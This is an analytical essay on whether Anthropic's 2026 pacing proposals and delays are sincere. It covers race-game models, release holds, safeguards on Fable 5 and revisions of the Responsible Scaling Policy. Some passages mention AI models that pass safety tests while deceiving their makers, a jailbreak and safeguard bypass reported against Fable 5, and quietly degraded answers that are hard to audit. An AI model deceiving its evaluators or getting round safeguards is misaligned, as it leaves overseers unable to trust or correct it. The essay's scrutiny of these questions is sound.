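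A larger danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because coming second is so much worse than winning. The two-lab game shows how this can happen. In the version where a lone racer gets 5, suppose there is a further disaster penalty of 3 for both labs whenever either one races. A lone racer now gets 2, so a joint pause worth 4 is easy to keep. But if its rival is already racing, a lab gets −1 by racing and −2 by pausing. It still races, because the danger is there either way. The result would change if a second racer added enough danger of its own.

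These models treat stopping as all or nothing or as a single decision to go first. Amodei's autumn proposal is about speed, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published a model of that twelve days after his essay. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of it. Profit grows at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The authors condense the danger of racing into a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

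- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing can both sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, between them. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. If the rival is the kind that paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to a permanently safe outcome. The parameters are invented, so the 1.5% is not an estimate of what Anthropic would lose. But the example shows that a leader can risk little by slowing down alone, and that whether the risk is worth taking depends on how the rival will respond.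 When Anthropic argues against pausing alone, it assumes that the rival won't slow down in response.

In this model, faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, while secrecy works against it. If rivals see an AI model only when its maker deploys it, a long delay before deployment lets a firm that cheats gain a bigger lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. This is an argument for prompt release, because a lab that sells its best model cannot be far ahead in secret. Embedded evaluators could provide the same information without a product launch, as long as their findings reach rivals.

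An older model leads to the opposite conclusion about information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, and the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The more precaution the winner took, the lower the chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success. At the maximum of 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

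The model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity when the ranges of capability and precaution are equally wide and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay in front. With five teams that know no one's capability, the chance is 80%. If the two uninformed teams mind each other's success only half as much, the chance falls to zero.

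In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can pause, one team always finishes, and each sets its precautions only once. The model therefore describes what happens when both labs race and why the payoff is so low. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to a pledge because firms can observe and respond to each other, so information makes punishment possible. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

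Their result on the number of teams is more awkward for Anthropic. When capabilities are unknown or public, every additional team raises the danger, and Anthropic's founders added a team. The company can reply that the model has every team follow the same rule, so it cannot represent a team that takes more care than its competitive position would suggest. Anthropic claims to be such a team, but that claim can't be tested with this model.

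### Whether taking part makes AI safer

Amodei says the way Anthropic operates could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He also says that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic lowers the overall risk only if it reduces risk by more than this acceleration adds.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's influence cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth and that the extra speed raises it by a quarter. The two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A risk of 10% would fall to 8% and then return to 10%. If there is only an even chance that rivals copy anything, the expected cut is a tenth, and an increase of about 11% would cancel it. Outsiders cannot observe either effect directly, because measuring it would require a comparison with an industry in which Anthropic never existed.

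There is some evidence that a frontier lab can influence its rivals. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh mention that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for pacing. OpenAI's commitment is stronger evidence than the executives' statements, which required nothing of them.

Accelerating AI development has become harder to defend, partly because of Amodei's own reasoning. He argues that extra time was worth little in 2023 and is worth a great deal now. If so, a company that brings dangerous capabilities forward by some months does more damage now than it would have in 2023. The strategy's benefits may have outweighed its harms then but not now. Anthropic can answer that this is why it has begun asking for a slower pace, and that it must stay at the front to be heard.

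Mowshowitz objects to the premise that good engineering and management, with a moderate amount of caution, can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify the race to the top, but that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If the premise is false, cutting the risk by a fifth may still leave a risk that no company should take.

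The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees mainly about how long a slowdown would need to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' "nebulous plans" for using AI to speed up safety research.

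Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the two-lab game, this amounts to denying that a lone pauser gets only 1, because a leader that pauses briefly keeps most of its lead. If a lone pauser gets 2.5, for example, and a lone racer gets 3, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. However, Lifland seems to have a national pause in mind, and a single American company has closer rivals than the United States does.

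### What finding would make the lab stop?

Every argument for continuing to build frontier models holds only if powerful AI can be built safely. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe otherwise is therefore an important part of the position, and it is only meaningful if some finding could change his mind.

Anthropic gave its fullest answer in 2023, when it described three possible worlds, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the last, Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a world close to that one, institutions might instead put their effort into safety research while AI progress halted. The company named the failure of its own safety techniques as a key indicator of such worlds.

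Such a world is difficult to recognise. Anthropic itself warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard safety tests could be safe, or it could be pretending to be. The company thought telling the two apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability (the attempt to reverse engineer what goes on inside a model) and "merely very difficult" with it.

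So one finding that ought to count would be that models pass every behavioural test while their internals show that they are deceiving their makers, and that retraining fails to fix this generation after generation. Even then, someone would have to decide how many failures are enough. The 2023 document also describes "medium-hard" scenarios, in which progress depends on interpretability succeeding, but it doesn't define the boundary between these and the near-impossible ones. A lab that gains from continuing will be tempted to treat each failure as another hard problem.

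Anthropic did choose a cautious default. It wrote that because signs of a pessimistic world could be sudden and hard to spot, it should always act as though it might be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds the company to that sentence. That standard has since become harder to meet. According to Infobae, Amodei conceded in a September essay that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, and he attributed incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

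A company could act as though the worst might be true without stopping, by testing more heavily or adopting the slower pace Amodei now wants. But if it holds that safety must be proven, it should be able to say what proof it has, and Mowshowitz asks for a much better safety case than the one in the November essay. If the company doesn't say in advance what finding would make it stop, its promise to stop is consistent with the rest of its position but gives outsiders little to rely on.

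### When a delay is evidence of sincerity

Showing that the position is consistent doesn't establish the lab's motive. Cheap talk, meaning statements that don't bind the speaker, can sometimes help two parties who want the same thing. It helps less here because a lab has reason to pledge a pause whether or not it intends to keep the pledge. In the game where a lone racer gets 3, a lab that intends to pause wants its rival to pause too, and so does a lab that intends to race, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The rival therefore can't tell from the pledge which kind of lab it is dealing with.

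A costly signal works only if sincere and strategic labs would behave differently. Suppose that delaying a training run costs $1 billion, and that a sincere lab values the added safety at $0.6 billion while a strategic lab values it at nothing. Delaying would also improve either lab's reputation with customers, recruits, investors and lawmakers. The sincere lab will delay if that gain is worth more than $0.4 billion, because the gain and the added safety are then worth more than the delay costs. The strategic lab will delay only if the gain in reputation is worth more than $1 billion.

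A delay therefore distinguishes the two kinds of lab only when the reputational gain is between $0.4 billion and $1 billion. Below that range neither lab delays, so a failure to delay doesn't prove insincerity. Both delay when the gain is above it, so outsiders can't infer a lab's motive from the delay. For a company worth about $2 trillion at its stock market debut, a 0.05% rise in value would be worth $1 billion, so a well-publicised delay could easily bring a large enough gain for both kinds of lab to choose it. This assumes investors would reward a delay, but they might well punish it.

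A delay separates sincere labs from insincere ones only for a certain range of reputational gains, and that range is as wide as the value the sincere lab places on the added safety. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run looks weak by this measure. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If a sincere lab valued those days at $0.1 billion, a delay costing $1 billion would separate it from an insincere lab only if the reputational gain were worth between $0.9 billion and $1 billion.

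The 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research drew less attention but may have more effect. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. He also values the wait as practice. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants required by law, Lifland estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they measure delay rather than safety.

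The most convincing sacrifice would be one the company meant nobody to notice, since it would bring no reputational gain. But outsiders usually learn of such sacrifices only when the company tells them, and it then gets credit for them. Delays are therefore best judged alongside conduct that is harder to turn into publicity, such as the detailed requests a company makes of lawmakers and what it lets outsiders publish.

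The table shows what to expect under each of the four readings of Anthropic's conduct. The row for mixed motives assumes that Anthropic puts safety ahead of business only when the sacrifice is small.

| Reading | Delays | Promises | Lobbying | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and coherent | Some cost more than they return in reputation | Keeps them even when rivals gain | Backs binding rules that would slow Anthropic too | Lets evaluators publish damaging findings |
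| Sincere, but with a flawed plan | Real, but too short to offset the speed it adds | Drops those that would cost it the lead | Backs real limits, but weaker than the danger calls for | Gives real access, which reveals inadequate safeguards |
| Strategic | Only cheap, forced or well-publicised ones | Prefers conditions that are unlikely to be met | Backs rules that burden rivals more | Offers access whose results it can control |
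| Mixed motives | Accepts short ones and avoids those that threaten its position | Keeps them until they become expensive | Supports regulation but resists its costliest parts | Opens up except where secrets or major sales are at stake |

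## What was held back, delayed and released

Anthropic's oldest example of restraint dates from 2022. It had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not offer it to the public until the following March. Few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become a mass-market product, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than ChatGPT's later success suggests. The delay is evidence of the company's motives only if it expected to lose that much by waiting. Outsiders couldn't check much at the time, since hardly any of them had seen the model.

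The events of 2026 are far better documented because Anthropic published launch dates and prices, and customers could see for themselves which models were available to them.

### Mythos Preview and the lost lead

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei replied on X with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the list included the hold on Mythos. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

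The estimate comes from the man defending the decision and includes no number, but outsiders can check parts of the story. Leaked drafts of Anthropic's blog posts revealed the model's existence on 26 March. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then ranked Mythos first in a simulated network built for hacking tests, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. So Anthropic did have a lead that spring, at least in hacking. It is harder to tell how much of that lead was gone by June. When the company launched Fable 5, it still claimed the best results on nearly every benchmark it had tried, so by its own comparison it had not lost all of its lead during the hold.

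Four months is also a high estimate of the hold, because every lab needs some time between finishing a model and selling it. Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview and open it to its first partners until 7 April, and Fable 5 came out nine weeks later. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list two other launches in those nine weeks, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, so customers kept getting better models, though not the best one.

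Anthropic gave up a lead in products by holding back Mythos Preview. Its researchers could still use the model during the hold, so the delay did not necessarily slow work on the next one. The hold kept a hacking tool away from criminals for a few months, but it did nothing about recursive self-improvement, the danger described in the June post.

Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A shortage would have forced it to limit access even if it had no concerns about hackers. It charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as it later did for Fable 5, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks unless it found more capacity.

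The restriction was also good publicity. Within hours of the announcement, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about the model. Sceptics doubted that it was so exceptional, and independent testers found that all eight open-source models they tried could identify one of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. Finding one of the same vulnerabilities doesn't make those models equal to Mythos Preview, which Mozilla reported using to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The danger was probably real, but the publicity offset some of what Anthropic gave up by holding the model back, so the restriction is weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's word "sacrificed" implies.

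### Fable 5 on sale, withdrawn and restored

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, or about biology and chemistry, or one that looks like distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model), the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

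The 5% is an average over all users, and some are affected much more than others. Most requests in biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who pays for Fable 5 may rarely get it. Amodei told Calvin that biologists joke about how strict these safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use the strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. He has an interest in saying so, but anyone with a subscription can test this restriction.

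Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks all of a model's forbidden abilities. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short testing period.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely and as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It gave up some convenience for speed, launching with filters that would annoy some customers instead of spending another month or two refining them.

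On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

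Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the company had added guardrails against the weakness, and it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

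The government imposed the shutdown, so it is not evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, even though nearly three weeks without its best product must have cost the company a good deal of money. If anything, the dispute is weak evidence of the opposite, because Anthropic argued for keeping the model on sale. But a sincere company that had tested its safeguards for thousands of hours and trusted the results would have argued the same.

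### Weaker answers for AI developers

Another limit on Fable 5 bore directly on the June warning. Mint reported that Anthropic was degrading the model's answers about high-end AI development, to make it less useful to people building AI tools that might lack the same safeguards. Users who asked about this stayed on Fable 5 and got a worse answer, whereas for hacking and bioweapons, Mint describes a notification and a switch to the older model. Anthropic's launch post listed the three areas its classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever the classifiers were triggered, but it did not mention the limit on AI development.

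Degrading an answer appeals to the company because a developer may not realise that anything is wrong, whereas after a refusal they would know to rephrase the question or use another model. This also makes the limit almost impossible to audit. A researcher who receives bad advice about a training run can't easily tell whether the answer was deliberately degraded or the model made a mistake, and might come to distrust good answers as well. To check, they would have to compare the answers with those from an unrestricted copy of the model, which few outsiders could get.

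The limit fits a safety motive and a competitive one equally well. If Fable 5 can speed up AI research, a company worried about recursive self-improvement ought to hold that ability back, because selling it to every lab in the world would speed up the whole race. A company worried about competitors would hold it back too. Anthropic's own engineers were using Claude to write most of the company's code, so the limit may have slowed other developers' research without slowing Anthropic's. One would also expect this from a lab that thinks it is more careful than the others. The limit probably cost Anthropic some sales to AI developers, and Mint found that the restrictions as a whole angered some of them, partly over who should get to decide which AI abilities are too dangerous to share.

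### The training delay

By the end of August Anthropic was slowing some of its own work. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, it suspended outside hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

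The largest single measure of the autumn was Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, which Amodei described in his essay of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, and it wanted the time mainly to improve both, including by protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz adds that he was prepared to postpone the run further.

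This delay comes close to the unilateral pause that Favaro and Clark had set aside in June, although it is short and covers a single training run. Anthropic put off the run without waiting for anyone, so its general objection to acting alone doesn't rule out small steps. It would be useful to know how large a step the company would take alone.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the top American labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland's estimate of two to three days refers to how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The two estimates are compatible because a delay can set a company back against its competitors while making very little difference to when those capabilities arrive.

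The pause may have set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the key paragraph on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes wondered whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and chips refining them anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended the company but pointed out that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much that autumn. A lab loses little of its lead by waiting if its closest rival has slowed down too.

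Anthropic could answer Archimedes by publishing the original schedule and a record of how it used its chips in December. The dates it has given are loose, since a run that moves from November to January could slip by six to 13 weeks. A third commenter, Jacob Young, expected an insider to blow the whistle if the company were using the delay as cover. That risk would deter an outright lie, but it wouldn't catch a delay that suited the company for ordinary technical reasons, because the company wouldn't have lied.

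### Staff, security and the 14-day wait

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the extra time for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle pretraining, running the models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing outside software with its own.

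RogerDearnaley counted the staff transfers among several sacrifices that made this more than a delay. They may well be the most telling of these, because skilled engineers are scarce, an engineer who is securing a cluster isn't making the next model smarter, and many employees would notice if the transfers weren't real. How much the transfers slow capability work depends on what share of each team left and for how long.

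Security is a less clear-cut sacrifice. Stolen weights would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government, and their theft would be a commercial disaster for the company that paid to train them. Anthropic wants to move more of its research onto the restricted systems to protect what Mathur calls its algorithmic secrets. Any company would want to guard secrets that valuable. Because safety and profit both favor security, the 18,000 repairs are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would put safety first when the two conflict.

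The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors is easier to state as a rule, so it comes closer to the predictability that Adler asked for. The amount of work lost during the wait depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make capability researchers 10% more productive than the old one did, they lose 1.4 days of work at the old pace. With a 50% gain, they would lose seven days.

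The real figure could be smaller, because the delay is counted from the end of training. A lab has to test a new model before letting its own staff use it, and if those tests take ten days, the rule adds only four. Safety work is exempt as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Safety research is not always easy to distinguish from capability research. Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier". Opus 5.5 would have been a difficult case, since the company said it performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The METR researchers inside Anthropic are probably the only outsiders who can see whether it follows the rule.

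### The hold on new releases

Amodei also disclosed a hold on launches until Anthropic gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the hold covers the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today reports that it covers "some" frontier models. The difference matters because a company that holds back some models can keep selling others. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei admitted to costly delays from holding back releases both to customers and inside the company. The internal holds are more interesting because keeping a model from its own researchers is the one kind of hold that would slow Anthropic's progress as well as its sales.

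He announced this three weeks after Fable 5.2 went on sale. Anthropic had released its Fable models 84 and then 69 days apart, and at that pace the next one wasn't due until the second half of January or the start of February. The Opus models had come 42 to 70 days apart since February 2026, which put the next one between 3 November and 1 December. By this rough estimate, the hold may have kept back one Opus model by the time Amodei wrote about it. The hold will get more expensive every month, and one that lasts into the spring would be much better evidence than one that ends in January.

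Business Today reports that the company continued smaller-scale research and development during the training delay, and the hold on launches covered only new models, not those already on sale. Between the September and November essays, the company launched four models, an app called Claude Duet in which Claude works as a proactive agent, and a service that links Claude to people's bank accounts.

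### What the timing can show

The June post came five days before Fable 5, and the September essay came ten days before Opus 5.5. The table helps estimate how often that would happen by chance. It lists the launches in the 180 days from 4 June to 30 November inclusive, except the return of Fable 5 on 1 July, which was not a new model. The last column counts the days that fall one to ten days before each launch, without counting any day twice.

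| Launch (2026) | Model | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 5 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 10 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 10 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 10 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 10 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 10 |
| Total | | 70 |

On 70 of the 180 days, or 39%, a launch was at most ten days away. If Anthropic had chosen the dates of its June and September statements at random, each would have had a 39% chance of coming that soon before a launch, and the chance that both did would be 15%. If the November essay is included, the chance that at least two of the three did rises to 34%, so the pattern is weak evidence that Anthropic timed its statements to launches.

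A critic can fairly object that Sonnet and Haiku are smaller, cheaper models, and that nobody would time a warning about superintelligence to promote Haiku. Counting only Fable and Opus, the share falls to 45 days in 180, or a quarter. The probability that both early statements would precede a launch by chance is then about 6%, and the probability that at least two of the three would is about 16%. This is more suggestive of deliberate timing, but still far from proof.

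The ten-day limit also helps the critics, because it is exactly as long as the gap in September. With a limit of five days, only the June post qualifies. With 14 days, half of all days in the period qualify. People who suspect hype would probably be just as suspicious of a warning that came soon after a launch, when reporters are still writing about the new model. Anthropic releases models so often that 136 of the 180 days (about three in four) were within ten days of a launch, before or after, so a warning published on a random day would probably have been near one.

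None of this rules out planning, because the calculation treats dates that Anthropic chose as random. On 28 May the company had told customers to expect models of the Mythos class within weeks, so whoever scheduled the June post knew a launch was coming. The launch was therefore already planned before the company asked for the option to pause. The calculation also doesn't cover the stock market listing, the coincidence that Fudan University pointed to in June.

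The number of launches is more informative than how close in time they were to the essays. Anthropic made four new models generally available in the 180 days before the June post and eight in the 180 days starting with its publication. Launches didn't slow after the September essay either, with four in the 100 days before it and four in the 80 days from its publication to the end of November.

More launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, since several of the eight were cheaper models that didn't raise peak capability. Models are also released months after they are trained, so most of what Anthropic sold in the autumn was probably in development before Amodei called for a slowdown. But Anthropic didn't space out its launches in September, which it could have done to set an example without a rival's permission or a new law. The training delay can't appear in this record until 2027,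 when the model that was due to start training in November is ready to sell.

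## Safety promises that were later changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The rule was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. Anthropic kept the rule through the first three revisions and removed it in the fourth.

### How the pause was meant to work

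Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths caused directly by an AI model. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it had a 50% success rate on tasks that tested whether it could begin to copy itself and survive without help.

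Each level required two kinds of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft of the weights, before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used the model, including its own staff. An ASL-3 model could be deployed only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

The pause worked as follows:

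1. Anthropic would test a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in method.
2. The tests would give an early warning, with the aim of leaving a sixfold margin before the model became dangerous.
3. If a test gave a warning and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on training.
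4. If they weren't ready, it would pause and study the model. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one. Otherwise it first had to define the next level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

If a model became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would give a warning from 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, before it reached 600. The margin therefore covered the gap between tests, as long as Anthropic could estimate the margin correctly.

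These steps did not depend on other labs, and a footnote ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

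Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it.

### From fixed tests to judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed how the company would decide whether a model was dangerous. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold margin, tested every six months instead of every three, and replaced preset tests with a written case that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. Early signs of self-copying would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter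 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development.

Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality, and that the science wasn't mature enough to set precise margins. These were good technical reasons, but a missed test is easier to prove than a bad judgement, so the change made the pause commitment harder to enforce long before Anthropic removed it.

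In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and critics said the company had dropped an earlier promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had committed to defining ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. When it announced the policy that year, it also promised to write the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3.

Anthropic had abandoned this commitment in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. It explained in the change log that capability thresholds don't come in discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

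The critics were right that Anthropic had removed the promise. But in the same version, Anthropic named some capabilities that would require more than ASL-3 protection, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and gave more detail about the safeguards these would need. It had done part of the promised work, but it no longer had to finish the rest before training a more dangerous model.

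Another revision took effect on 14 May. The only insiders Anthropic had previously excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the bioweapons threat came from many people using an unguarded one, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft. The argument is reasonable, but relaxing the standard in the month of the launch, when it first applied to a new model, makes it look as though the launch took priority.

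### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It replaced the old rule with Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it grades itself. Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

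Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines for now as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The table compares these commitments with the 2023 rule for a model whose safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
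| All rivals with such models can show strong safety | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause | No commitment to delay |
| Rivals' position or safety is unclear | Pause | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's revised policy requires a delay only if there is "clear evidence" that the company is ahead or "strong evidence" that its rivals are careful. If it is uncertain about its rivals, it can continue. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy is looser than that, since the commitment also lapses if a rival may soon develop such a model, even if the rival never releases it.

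If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals create similar risks anyway, its board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, which must explain how the risks compare. In 2023 the company had rejected this justification for its own models.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was its objection to pausing alone, which it repeated in June. It also warned that careful developers who paused while others continued would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

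Anthropic had also hoped in 2023 that other companies would adopt similar policies, which would become industry standards or shape the law. Some of that happened. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law. But the policies didn't produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments acted slowly.

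After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.1 of its policy on 2 April. This version stated that the company might pause in situations the appendix didn't cover, but it did not restore the obligation to pause. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification. In the July version, the company promises to "strongly consider" pausing in those situations.

### Too expensive, or pointless alone?

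Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic dropped the commitment when it became expensive. The post compares the policy's history with the company's valuation, which was about $4 billion when Anthropic made the commitment and $183 billion in September 2025, when the commitment was still in force. Anthropic removed the commitment in the same month that it raised money at a $380 billion valuation. The post admits that this doesn't show cause, and it is weak evidence, because the valuation was rising so fast that almost any later revision would have come at a new high.

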